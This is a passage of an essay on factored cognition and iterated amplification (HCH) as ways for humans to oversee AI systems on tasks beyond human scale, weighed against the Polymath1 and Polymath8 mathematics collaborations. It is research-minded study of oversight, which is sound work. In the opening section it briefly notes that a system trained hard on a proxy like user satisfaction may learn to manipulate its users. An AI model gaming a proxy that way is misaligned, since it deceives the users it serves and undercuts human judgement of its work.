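# Can divided, collaborative reasoning go beyond what any one contributor could conceive?

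## Factored cognition and the claim to be tested

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into small questions that people, or AI systems standing in for them, can answer without knowing the rest. Each of them may split a question again before answering it. Firms have always divided work, but factored cognition is stricter because each sub-task must be self-contained. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that the problem involves physics.

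Interest in the idea comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Developers train these systems partly on human judgement, by having people demonstrate a task or rate the system's attempts at it. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor take in enough information to judge someone else's performance. Their examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A rater could wait a few years to see how the economy does, but the system would then learn very slowly. Developers could instead train the system on a stand-in such as user satisfaction, but a system that pursues the stand-in hard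 enough may learn to manipulate its users. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, start from the same worry, that safety depends on human oversight while the systems people oversee keep getting more capable.

The hope is that a person who cannot judge a whole answer can still judge a small step towards it. With enough small steps, an answer could rest on human judgement even if no person could have judged it directly. For this to work, it must be possible to divide hard questions into steps that people can judge, and the recombined answer must surpass what any of the people involved could have reached alone. People have run rough tests of this claim about how thinking works for years, not always intentionally, in open mathematics projects and citizen science, and recently with teams of AI agents.

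### Amplify, then distil

Amplification makes a question-answerer stronger by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself or to assistants. Suppose an assistant cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together they have answered a question that the assistant could not answer alone, and the person did not need to know any chemistry.

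Stacking many levels of this is slow and soon becomes absurdly expensive, which is where distillation comes in: training one model to give directly the answers that an amplified group produces. (Elsewhere the word often means training a small model on a larger one's outputs.) Christiano and his co-authors alternate the two. Call the human expert H and the model in training X. One round goes like this:

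1. The trainers draw a question from a large stock. H asks a sub-question that would help, X answers it, and H asks another in the light of that answer. After a fixed number of turns H writes an answer to the original question, and the trainers keep the whole record.
2. Because H's time is scarce, a second model learns from these records to imitate H's part, meaning which sub-questions H asks and how H puts the answers together. It never has to learn to solve the whole problem unaided.
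3. The imitator, with X to consult, works through far more questions than H could, and leaves a large pile of question-and-answer pairs.
4. X trains on those pairs until it can produce in one go what previously took the imitator and several calls to X.

The next round starts with a better X, though in the actual implementation all four processes run at the same time and "rounds" only simplify the explanation. At the beginning, X answers at random and H ignores it, so X learns only what H can do unaided. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X then learns to answer those. H with helpers stays "modestly smarter" than X alone, and X keeps learning to match it. The finished model need not reason in the small steps that produced its training data; it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

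Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, X is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. This is easy to decompose, because shuffling 2k times is the same as shuffling k times and then k times again. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

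The decomposer, however, was a hand-written program, not a person. OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked, explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that a real human would have introduced complications. The experiment therefore shows that the training loop is stable given a good decomposition. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment does not test whether people can find decompositions for messy real questions.

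### A tree with 1,365 people

The idealised version of amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a tree in which a person answers a question with the help of people who can each consult further people in the same way. In the pure form, the tree is infinitely deep and everyone in it is a copy of the same person. If every round of amplification and distillation went perfectly, X would come to approximate a huge tree of this kind, so the limits of HCH are a reasonable guide to the limits of the method.

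A finite tree is easier to picture. Give each person 15 minutes and four sub-questions, and let the tree run five levels below the person at the top, whose position is the root. That makes

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 people,

and at a quarter of an hour each they put in about 341 hours of work. If everyone sends out all four sub-questions at once, the whole thing takes around an hour and a half by the clock.

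Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, an example that Christiano and colleagues work through. The person at the root might ask which design is more useful to riders, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Whoever gets the question about cost asks about construction, upkeep, disruption to the city, and how to weigh money now against money later. The person with the construction question asks for comparable projects. Near the bottom of the tree, someone finds out what a tram line in another city cost per kilometre, without knowing why anyone needs the figure. Each person sees at most one question and four answers, so the person at the root reads four short answers and makes a recommendation without meeting the other 1,360 contributors.

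Short messages alone would severely limit this scheme. A person cannot ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car if the novel will not fit in the question. Messages can therefore contain references to longer documents, which the recipient opens a piece at a time. Ought, a research non-profit, built software on this plan (Patchwork, then Mosaic) in its *Factored Cognition* project, though strictly divided groups often struggled in its trials with people. With references, a tree of patient people can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can. So HCH will not fail on a problem because the tree is unable to run the right procedure, but somebody has to come up with that procedure, and each person has only fifteen minutes.

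The tree also grows fast. With twenty levels below the root, it needs about 1.5 trillion people. Distillation is supposed to avoid this, since each round adds a level while the person at the top still consults only four helpers.

### Three ways of going beyond a contributor

A group can "surpass" its members in quite different senses. It surpasses them *in amount* when it produces more than any one of them could finish in the time available. The tree, for example, does 341 hours of work in a morning. This is no more mysterious than the work of a census office, which does the same sort of thing on a far larger scale.

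A group goes beyond its members *in grasp* when it reaches a result that none of them holds, or could check, as a whole. The transit recommendation is a mild case. A severe one would be a good textbook on general relativity written by a tree of people who each work for one day and have never studied calculus. None of them can learn the theory in a day, so any understanding of it would have to be spread across a great many people, and the individual sentences would still have to be correct.

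Going beyond *in conception* is the most ambitious: the group reaches an idea that no member could have had alone, even with ample time.

Amplification needs the tree to go beyond its members in grasp. If some member could hold the whole answer and check it, that member could act as the judge, and the tree would only save time. The tree does not need to outdo a member who has unlimited time, and HCH cannot do that, because everyone in the tree is the same person and one copy with a notebook could play every part. That copy would write the main question on the first page and the four sub-questions on the next four, work down through all 1,365 pages, and carry the answers back up. At forty hours a week this would take about eight and a half weeks, and the notebook would then hold whatever the tree would have produced. The person keeping it may still not understand the answer, just as someone's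 notebook could contain a correct textbook on relativity that they are unable to follow, so this argument does not rule out the tree going beyond its members in grasp.

For HCH, then, "beyond in conception" has meaning only relative to a time limit. One person would need about 42 million years to play every part in the twenty-level tree, so an idea from that tree is out of a lone thinker's practical reach, but only because of the amount of work. Real collaborations can also reach new ideas by combining different people's knowledge, which a tree of identical copies can't do. A chemist and a geometer, for example, may find something that neither would have found alone, because neither could play the other's part without first spending years learning it.

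The time limit also suggests where amplification is most vulnerable. Some ideas come only to people who have worked on a problem for months, and no member of the tree has that long. To oversee a system that has such ideas, the tree must at least be able to check them in small pieces, and to match the system it would have to find them too. Checking is surely easier than finding, and a proof is the standard example of a long argument that can be broken into short steps, but many of the questions people want to give AI systems have no proof.

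### One hour against a hundred years

A comparison from the arguments over HCH illustrates this difficulty. It contrasts a person at the top of a tree in which everybody has one hour with a single person who thinks for a century. Most people would expect the century of thinking to produce something extraordinary. Should they expect the same of the tree?

Both the lone thinker and the tree break the problem down. Anyone who thinks for long about anything, even a birthday present, keeps producing smaller questions (what are her hobbies? what has she complained about lately?). With a century to think, the lone thinker can pose a question, make some progress, see that it was the wrong question and pose a better one, millions of times over, while the person at the top of the tree can do this perhaps twenty times in their hour.

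A crude model shows why that could matter. Suppose the value of an answer is proportional to how well the asker already understands the problem, because better understanding leads to better questions. If each answer adds a fraction c to current understanding, then t questions multiply understanding by (1 + c)^t. Suppose the person in the tree gets thorough answers, so that c is one tenth, and asks twenty questions. Their understanding grows by a factor of about 6.7. Suppose the century thinker spends only a few seconds on each question and gains a thousandth as much from it, so that c is 0.0001, but asks a million questions. Their understanding grows by a factor of 1.0001^1,000,000, a number with 44 digits. The inputs are invented, and real progress comes in jumps and long stalls, so the sizes of these factors mean nothing. The relevant feature of the model is that understanding grows exponentially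 with the number of questions.

Much of that conclusion rests on holding c fixed regardless of the size of the tree underneath, but a sub-question that goes to a hundred thousand people should bring back more than one that goes to four. Even so, a superb answer to a poorly chosen question is of little use, and the person choosing the question has known the problem for only ten minutes. The best response for defenders of the tree is to delegate the choice as well, asking first "what approach should we take to this?" and then "what happens when we take it?". Whether this works depends on whether finding the next useful question can itself be divided among people. If good questions mostly occur to people who have already tried bad ones, asking for the perfect question up front is about as hard as asking for the solution. The common experience of being stuck suggests that this is often the case,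 since a stuck person usually lacks an angle on the problem and so has no sub-question to delegate.

The tree is also limited because its contributors can communicate only in writing. People in a branch may spend a thousand hours on a sub-question and send back only a page or so to the person who asked it. They may leave out a side remark that was the key to the main problem, because none of them knew what the main problem was. Skills that people learn from hundreds of worked examples can hardly be passed on this way.

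None of this proves that large trees fail. The notebook argument even limits how much the comparison can show. In a century of sixteen-hour days, one person could play every part in a tree of one-hour thinkers nine levels deep, but not ten. A deeper tree does more work than the lone thinker could copy out in that time, so intuition about long-lived geniuses is little help in judging it.

### What human groups can stand in for

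Nobody can build HCH out of people, so the evidence has to come from groups that resemble it in some ways. Crowdsourcing, or farming out small jobs to many people online, looks closest. Kittur, Smus and colleagues' CrowdForge toolkit splits complex jobs for paid online workers into three kinds of step: partitioning the job, having many workers each do a part, and merging the results. These steps can nest, as they do in the tree. But crowdsourcing normally serves a client who understands the job and could do it, given the time. The crowd makes the job cheaper or faster, so it goes beyond the client in the amount of work done. Factored cognition has to succeed when no client understands the job and when working out how to split it is part of the task.

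Open scientific collaborations are more ambitious than most crowdsourcing, and they benefit from breaking the rules of the ideal. Their members know the overall goal. On an engineering project, the best fix for a problem with the laser may be a change to the software, which someone who has seen only the laser question won't suggest. Members also learn as they go, so a regular participant knows far more after a month than a worker who spends fifteen minutes on the project. They choose their own tasks, so a problem can stay open until someone with the right trick sees it, whereas in the tree whoever receives a question has to answer it. They also differ in skill. All four differences make the record of human collaboration look too favourable to HCH. The difference in skill may matter less for amplification in practice, since every copy of a single AI model can know some chemistry and some geometry.

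Other differences make the human record too harsh a test. Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification needs only *some* improvement. If ten copies of a model together do ten per cent better than one, that is enough to train on, but a team of ten people who managed the same would not be worth its cost. Copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that are hard to split into parallel tasks, and they don't lose interest when the problem gets dull. Human projects involve hundreds or thousands of people, mostly without practice at dividing problems, whereas in theory enormous numbers of contributors would follow a refined method.

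The same paper adds that copies have no politics, since each is trained only to answer the question it is given. This deserves less weight than the paper gives it. Companies of twenty people who like each other and want the same thing still duplicate work and misread each other's requests. In a very large tree, a wrong answer that sounds urgent and persuasive could be passed up by a series of honest people, each reporting what seemed most important.

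Christiano and colleagues are encouraged that human organisations often far outperform individuals. Some organisations also understand more than any of their members do. For example, probably no one at an aircraft manufacturer could check the entire aeroplane. But everyone there knows they are building an aeroplane, and the success of a group with that much shared context is weak evidence of what strangers with fifteen minutes each could do. When a group with shared context gets stuck for lack of an idea, though its members are still willing to work, that is stronger evidence against the tree, because the tree would have faced the same problem with less context.

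## The density Hales–Jewett theorem, 2009

On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. Large groups had already worked on mathematical problems that divide naturally into parts, such as the classification of finite simple groups and the search for record primes, which used thousands of idle PCs. Gowers asked whether problems that do not divide naturally are always best left to one, two or three people.

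Gowers was partly responding to Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science. Nielsen quoted most of Gowers's post, with comments, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Gowers thought a crowd might help because solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and a larger group is more likely to get lucky. People also know different things, including little tricks and which plausible-looking lemmas are false, that someone working alone can take weeks to find out. Ideally, the problem would be solved "with no single individual having to think all that hard". A "super-mathematician", whose brain was spread across many people's brains, would do the hard thinking. Gowers hoped that every big idea breaks down into a sequence of small ones, which is very nearly the hope behind factored cognition.

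The post came with twelve ground rules, which grew to fifteen after several days of discussion. The ones that matter most here are:

- Keep comments short and easy to follow, and post ideas before thinking them through.
- Don't go away and work in private. If a question looks like two weeks' work, explain why it seems answerable and see whether the group gets there sooner.
- Write out technical details only when others want them, and package the result as a module, a short statement that people can use without understanding its proof.
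- Publish under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion.

A module lets people use a result without knowing how it was obtained. Factored cognition also requires that the person producing the result can ignore what it is for, which Gowers's rules did not require. *'But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'* (Barany, 2010), a sociological study of the project, notes that the participants did not intend the work to be highly parallelisable. They wanted something like a good conversation at a blackboard, with more people.

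### Nine points and seven lines

Gowers chose a problem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On an ordinary 3-by-3 board, each square can have a two-digit label, from 11 to 33, using only the digits 1, 2 and 3. A combinatorial line comes from a template with at least one star, such as 2\* or \*\*. Replacing every star by 1, then by 2, then by 3 gives the three squares of the line. Of the 16 two-character strings made from 1, 2, 3 and the star, 9 have no star, so there are 7 lines: three rows, three columns and the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, doesn't count, because its first digit rises while its second falls.

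Someone can fill at most six of the nine squares without completing a line, because the three rows don't overlap and each needs an empty square. Leaving 11, 22 and 33 empty achieves six, since every row, every column and the diagonal then has an empty square.

In n dimensions, each square has n digits, and the board has 3^n squares and 4^n − 3^n combinatorial lines. By the density Hales–Jewett theorem, the largest share of squares that can be filled without completing a line shrinks towards zero as n grows. For example, once n is large enough, every set containing at least one per cent of the squares contains a complete line. The same holds for any other fixed percentage above zero, and with any fixed number of symbols in place of three.

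Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the theorem in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, but their proof gave no effective bound on how large n has to be. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, one that reasons directly about the squares and lines. He proposed trying a particular strategy on the three-symbol case and, if it failed, finding out why. Closely related theorems had elementary proofs, so he was fairly sure this one did too.

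The result would still be important. The theorem implies Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the numbers from 1 to n must contain evenly spaced sequences of any chosen length, provided n is large enough. Earlier proofs of Szemerédi's theorem had each led to new research. But the group never had to worry that it was trying to prove something false, and *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later collaboration, describes the goal as "specific, and feasible-looking".

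### From 38 observations to a proof

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 brief observations. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project*, six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. The six were a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors. One of the professors was Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields medallist, who started a parallel discussion on his own blog four days later.

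In the main thread, participants tried one approach after another. By 13 February they had opened separate discussions of a technique from graph theory called triangle removal, of ways to measure how random a set looks, and of possible proof strategies in general. The Polymath1 wiki, where they kept reference material, listed eight starting points, most of them borrowed from proofs of related theorems. It also included two outlines of the kind of argument that eventually worked, of which only the second succeeded.

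That argument is a density increment. Klazar (2012), in *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a set A fills a fraction δ of a very large board and contains no line.
2. Show that the board contains a smaller board, still of high dimension, on which A fills at least δ + c. The gain c depends on δ and the number of symbols, and it never shrinks as the density rises.
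3. A has no line on the smaller board either, so repeat the step there. If δ is 10 per cent and c is one percentage point, then after 91 rounds A fills at least 101 per cent of some board. That is impossible, so A must have contained a line.

All the difficulty is in step 2, which has two halves. The first half finds a structured region where A has density above δ. With three symbols, this region is the overlap of two sets. Changing any 1s to 3s or 3s to 1s never moves a square into or out of the first set, and the same is true of 2s and 3s for the second. The second half divides the region into smaller boards, apart from a few leftover squares. A's overall density on these boards is still above δ, so its density is above δ on at least one of them. The region must be large enough that the leftover squares can't cancel the gain in density.

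The wiki had a separate page for each half, one on how line-free sets correlate with structured sets and one on how to get from a structured set to a smaller board. These were the kind of modules Gowers had asked for. Someone could check one half while trusting the other, though it is hard to see how anyone would have thought of looking for either half without knowing the plan that joined them.

The Polymath proof follows the model of Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi's proof of the corners theorem, which used a density increment. The theorem says that a dense set of points in a large square grid contains the three corners of some right-angled triangle with two equal sides parallel to the grid. Ajtai and Szemerédi's argument was one of the eight starting points on the wiki, so much of the group's achievement was finding out which known argument would transfer and adapting it.

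It is harder to say who supplied each step, because the wiki arranges the strategies by their mathematics, not by author. In *Update on the polymath project*, Nielsen (2009) saw excellent mathematicians following up small leads, watching many ideas fail and slowly accumulating small insights in the first week, with no great leaps. But on 24 February Gowers posted "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)", which sounds like the ordinary experience of one person seeing how something works. Barany quotes the comment to illustrate how people numbered their posts and does not explain what Gowers had got.

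Much of the discussion led nowhere, as research usually does. Varshney's *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) mapped which comments referred to which. The largest connected group contained 299 comments, and many smaller groups were dead ends. Some comments in the largest group combined many earlier ones, and some contributed to many later ones. Both patterns were far weaker in the ancient Greek proofs that Varshney used for comparison.

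On 10 March, 37 days after the start, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The proof covered any number of symbols, not just three. Gowers told Rehmeyer (2010), in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, that this was "a huge surprise", because in related problems the case of four had been far more difficult than three. This good luck came from the mathematics, not from the size of the group. Both halves of step 2 for k symbols follow from the theorem for k − 1, so the proof can go from two symbols to three, from three to four and so on, starting from the case of two, which is a classical result called Sperner's theorem.

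In Tao's thread, meanwhile, contributors sought the exact size of the largest set without a line on a three-symbol board of each dimension. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010) gives the sizes for dimensions 0 to 6 as 1, 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450. The last of these is still 62 per cent of the 729 squares, so small boards give little sign that the share eventually falls to zero. A six-dimensional board has 2^729 possible sets, a 220-digit number, so the contributors could not check them all and had to combine computer searches with arguments by hand. They also worked out the corresponding numbers for boards on which the other kind of diagonal counts as a line.

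This side of the project was easier to divide. The contributors kept a spreadsheet of the best upper and lower bounds, and one person could improve an entry or speed up the search program without following the work on a general proof. This work on bounds led to a second paper, but the elementary proof came from the other thread.

### Counting the crowd

Reports of the project's size differ because they count different things. After the first week Nielsen skimmed nearly 300 comments and found "14 or so" people who had contributed mathematics, noting that the number would be considerably higher if it included those who had only discussed how the collaboration should work. The usual figure, 27, counts the people who wrote the roughly 800 mathematical comments up to 10 March. Ten days later Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted only people with a notable mathematical contribution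 on the project's timeline, and found 23. By then the two blogs together held more than 1,000 mathematical comments.

Once a productive approach had emerged, the group shrank to a core of about six. This is the most useful number for judging how the proof came about, more so than the larger ones above. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors and ended up with "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

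Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, whose analysis Varshney summarises, found that a small fraction of the participants, above all Gowers and Tao, wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something that influenced the argument. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues later found that activity was concentrated among fewer people in Polymath research projects than in similar efforts on olympiad problems.

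### Short comments, long hours

Gowers told Rehmeyer afterwards, "I'm not sure I believe in the original idea of a super-brain." The participants had worked too hard for that description to fit. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who later did most of the writing-up, said he needed four or five hours of thought a day to produce one small idea or question.

This matters for factored cognition because short comments don't show that the group had broken a hard problem into small pieces of work. The average comment was only about 210 words long, but O'Donnell's short contributions took hours, and he had been thinking about the whole problem for weeks. Someone with fifteen minutes and no idea of the purpose could have written a comment of the same length, though it might not have been useful.

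Gowers came to much the same view. He had hoped that many people could make small contributions, but had overlooked that even a small one requires a grasp of the big picture. Few people were willing to put in that effort. Boris Bukh, a Cambridge mathematician who made important early contributions, stopped after a few days because the project took up a lot of his time and he felt he was duplicating other people's work.

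Even those who stayed needed help following the discussion. Gowers and Tao numbered the comments, split the discussion into threads and kept posting summaries, and Barany thinks their running assessments of what looked promising strongly shaped the direction of the research. One participant complained mildly about how hard it was to keep up with "a certain pair of powerhouses". Even a good approach was likely to falter if nobody could explain it well enough in a blog comment. The written message was again a bottleneck, even though these were experts who shared a field and could ask each other what they meant.

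Nielsen, in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, doubts that the project could simply have recruited more people. Each new participant adds to what all the others have to read, and beyond a certain size people stop working on the problem and only try to follow the conversation. He guesses that the project was near that limit, and already past it for some people who wanted to join.

Some rough arithmetic supports him. The 27 contributors wrote 170,000 words in 37 days, or about 4,600 a day. If a mathematician reads them at 60 words a minute (a guess, and surely too fast for the harder comments), keeping up takes an hour and a quarter a day. At the same average rate, a hundred people would write about 17,000 words a day, which would take nearly five hours to read. That is all the time O'Donnell had for thinking.

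Open-source software projects avoid this problem through their structure. A newcomer can read the current code without reading the arguments that led to it, and can pick a small job from a list of known bugs. Gowers imagined something similar for mathematics, which he called a "proof-discovery tree". A main page would hold the general strategy, subpages would address the questions it raised, and further subpages would address the questions that came out of those. A branch would end when somebody had definitively answered its question. In what he called his "ultimate fantasy", everybody would work on local questions without anyone taking a global view, and a computer could check whether the tree had succeeded.

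That is close to HCH, and Gowers described it just after watching a group of very good mathematicians fail to work that way. He left open whether the need for the big picture was essential to mathematics or a by-product of running a project through blog comments. Polymath1 can't settle the question, because nobody there tried to work without the big picture.

### Faster, and perhaps more inventive

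There is good evidence, though mostly testimony, that the group got more done than any member would have alone. Gowers compared the experience to driving a car instead of pushing it. A lone researcher may spend days on a calculation before finding out why it can't work, whereas in a group somebody often sees the reason at once. Nobody knows how long Gowers would have taken by himself. Some of the gain may not have required other people, since he also found that writing a blog post about a problem gave him new ideas.

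It is much less clear whether the group conceived of anything its members could not have conceived alone. Gowers had got stuck with his own approach, and the final proof took a different one, so the collaboration did get him somewhere he had not reached alone. But the plan adapted a published argument in a field he knew extremely well, and the question is whether he or Tao could have thought of it alone with ample time. In March 2009 another mathematician, Tim Austin, released his own proof of the theorem, which took a different, non-elementary route and cited the project's work as crucial. One person could evidently build on the group's ideas, but that does not show that one person would have had them.

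The collaboration did not produce a proof beyond what one person could understand. The core participants understood all of it, and a patient outsider can too. Klazar, who wrote his exposition partly to teach himself the argument, worked through the whole proof and noticed an apparent slip in the published paper. The contributors seem to have forgotten that cutting out a smaller board also reduces a certain density. Klazar added the missing factor, which changes a bound, but the theorem still holds.

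## Bounded gaps between primes, 2013–2014

Four years after the density Hales–Jewett project, another Polymath project, on the gaps between primes, came much closer to dividing up its work. These gaps grow on average, from about 28 near a trillion to about 55 near a trillion trillion. But pairs of primes only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, keep appearing among larger numbers, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them.

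H1 is the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often between consecutive primes, or lim inf (p_{n+1} − p_n), where p_n is the nth prime. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that H1 = 2. Until 2013 nobody could prove that H1 was finite. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come closest by proving that H1 is at most 16, assuming the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, an unproved claim about how evenly primes are spread. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved without any unproved assumption that H1 is at most 70,000,000.

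Zhang's proof uses tuples, which are lists of increasing whole numbers such as (0, 2, 6). Adding a whole number n to each entry of this tuple gives n, n + 2 and n + 6. A tuple is admissible if, for every prime p, its entries miss at least one remainder on division by p. The tuple (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its entries leave all three possible remainders on division by 3. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, and the only three primes in this pattern are 3, 5 and 7. The tuple (0, 2, 6) is admissible. Its entries are all even, so they miss the remainder 1 on division by 2. They leave remainders 0, 2 and 0 on division by 3, so they miss the remainder 1 there too, and three numbers can't cover all the remainders for 5 or any larger prime. This pattern gives the primes 5, 7, 11, then 11, 13, 17, then 17, 19, 23, and mathematicians expect it to give infinitely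 many such triples.

Zhang proved a weaker result for much longer tuples. An admissible tuple of k = 3,500,000 numbers contains at least two primes at infinitely many positions along the number line. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the tuple, and Zhang had an admissible tuple of that length less than 70,000,000 wide. Proving the same result for a smaller k, or finding a narrower tuple, would therefore lower the bound. The Polymath8 wiki, *Bounded gaps between primes*, gives the width H as roughly k log k.

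### A production line

Zhang had knowingly left room to lower his bound, and readers soon began to do so. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, a retrospective by participants, records that Mark Lewko lowered it to 63,374,611 in an offhand comment on the website MathOverflow a week after the preprint. By the end of May, a blog post by Scott Morrison had lowered it to 59,470,640, and other mathematicians started improving on that in the comments. Terence Tao had intended to spend a few minutes on the problem but kept coming back to it.

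These first gains required only the first two pages of Zhang's paper, since they kept k at 3,500,000 and looked for narrower tuples. The next twenty or so pages showed how Zhang had arrived at that k, and the group began to lower k as well. In June the participants agreed to treat Morrison's post as the start of the eighth Polymath project. By the second week of June, Tao and a few others had read all of Zhang's paper, and the project had five loosely linked groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line.

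The chain of results began with distribution estimates. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, with about a quarter ending in each digit. The last digit is the remainder on division by 10, and a distribution estimate limits how uneven such splits can be for many divisors q at once. An older result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, covers values of q up to about the square root of the primes, or about a million for primes near a trillion. The hardest and newest part of Zhang's proof went slightly further, for values of q with only small prime factors.

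A sieve then turns the estimate into a value of k. It gives each position n of the tuple a weight w(n), never negative, which is large where the numbers in the tuple look likely to be prime. Write P(n) for the number of primes that the tuple contains at position n. If

∑ w(n) (P(n) − 1) > 0,

where the sum runs over n from x to 2x, then P(n) must be at least 2 somewhere, because otherwise no term would be positive. In other words, the weighted average number of primes must exceed one. A stronger distribution estimate lets mathematicians prove this for shorter tuples.

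An improvement passed along the line as follows:

1. Zhang had reduced the distribution estimate to three kinds of sum, called Types I, II and III. One group worked on Types I and II and a second on Type III, which uses deep results of Pierre Deligne. Suppose the first group finds a better estimate for the Type I sums.
2. The combinatorics group puts the three types together and works out how much further the distribution estimate for primes now reaches.
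3. The sieve group converts the new estimate into a smaller k.
4. The tuple group looks for the narrowest admissible tuple with k numbers. Its width is the new bound on H1.

For several weeks this produced new values daily. The last link is the easiest to see in isolation. Pintz (2013), in *A note on bounded gaps between primes*, went through Zhang's argument by himself and lowered k to 181,000, for which he had a tuple 2,530,338 wide. Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT, supplied one of the same length that was 2,326,476 wide. That took 8 per cent off the bound without anyone improving the number theory. (Pintz withdrew the preprint in July, by which time the project had corrected some of its arithmetic and gone well past it.)

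| k | Bound on H1 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 | A narrower tuple |
| 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 | More careful numerical work in the sieve |
| 34,429 | about 390,000 | A better weight function for the sieve |
| 26,024 | about 280,000 | Pintz's constants, with corrections |
| 632 | 4,680 | Many further gains, ending with the Type I estimates |

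The group reached the last row over the summer. By the end of June, the Type II and Type III estimates were good enough that they no longer limited the result, and almost all the remaining progress came from new ideas about Type I.

### Why this problem came apart

Each group needed very little from the one before it. The tuple group needed only one number, so someone could look for a narrow tuple with 632 entries without knowing what a distribution estimate was. The search for a proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem never offered a sub-task this self-contained. Zhang's techniques were well outside Sutherland's main expertise, and Sutherland at first followed the news casually. He joined after noticing that the kind of search algorithm he knew about could be used to find narrow tuples. Wouter Castryck, a postdoctoral researcher, joined what he called "team H" in the same way and learned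 about the rest of the proof later, from the blog.

The links were well defined enough for the participants to automate most of them. A public database recorded the narrowest known tuple for every k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code turned any improvement in the three types of estimate into a new distribution estimate, and that into a new k. A computer could also confirm that a tuple was admissible, so nobody had to trust the person who found it, but people had to check the estimates. Gergely Harcos, a Budapest number theorist who prefers to check every line, acted as an early referee, though he also posted several purported proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false.

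The project also had a public score, since anyone could see whether an idea had lowered H1. Ten minutes' work might bring a brief world record, which Tao admits was part of the attraction. Maynard, who joined in the second phase, found the work suited to short bursts while travelling. These bursts could still add up to a lot of time, and Sutherland spent most of his summer on the project.

The project also gained from bringing together people who knew different things, because specialists could contribute results they had not yet used. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson contributed a simpler and stronger approach to the Type III estimates, developed from work that three of them had done a few months earlier. Michel thinks that without an open project they would never have published such a technical improvement, and would probably have forgotten it.

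However, the participants took the decomposition from Zhang's proof. The types of sum, the sieve and the tuple were already stages in his argument, and the five groups formed only after a few people had read it through. Participants in factored cognition would have to find a decomposition without a finished proof to start from.

The stages were also less separate than the production line suggests. The sieve calculations had safely ignored a term that shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the term began to matter once progress elsewhere had reduced k to around 6,000. Pintz, who had been following the work closely, found a more efficient way to truncate the sieve, which almost eliminated the term and brought k down to about 5,000. In a strictly divided system, someone working on one stage might have kept ignoring the term after other people's progress had made that unsafe.

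### Who held the 163 pages?

After reaching a bound of 4,680, the participants spent several months writing up the work, drafting different sections in parallel. They were surprised that the paper came to 163 pages, three times the length of Zhang's. Tao observed that the format had cut the research into manageable pieces, so no participant had to absorb the entire argument at any one time during the research. This is the strongest evidence from the two projects that a group can grasp more than any of its members can.

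Some contributors certainly did not understand the whole argument. Castryck says he did not grasp every detail, which he found "somewhat uncomfortable" as a coauthor and thought might be inherent in a production line. But Tao's remark is only about how much people had to absorb at one time, which leaves open whether anyone had absorbed all of it by the end. Tao must have come close. He wrote posts explaining the sieve, all three types of estimate and how they fit together, and he wrote programs to verify others' numerical results. Sutherland says the project worked partly because it had a leader who could see the whole picture.

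Kowalski, a professor at ETH in Zurich, felt obliged to read the finished draft because the project listed him as a participant. He had planned a quick review but ended up checking the whole text line by line and reproducing every numerical constant. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake and no numbers that needed changing. The referees later found a few more slips.

So at least one member could check the whole result, and by the strict definition the group did not go beyond what a single member could grasp. It worked productively for a summer without anyone needing to keep the whole argument in mind, and then an expert went through it. That is useful, but much less than amplification needs. Kowalski thinks that without somebody like Tao, a similar paper by a loose organisation of authors, none of whom fully mastered every part, could have serious problems with its correctness. HCH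 has nobody in Tao's or Kowalski's role to check the whole argument.

### A different sieve

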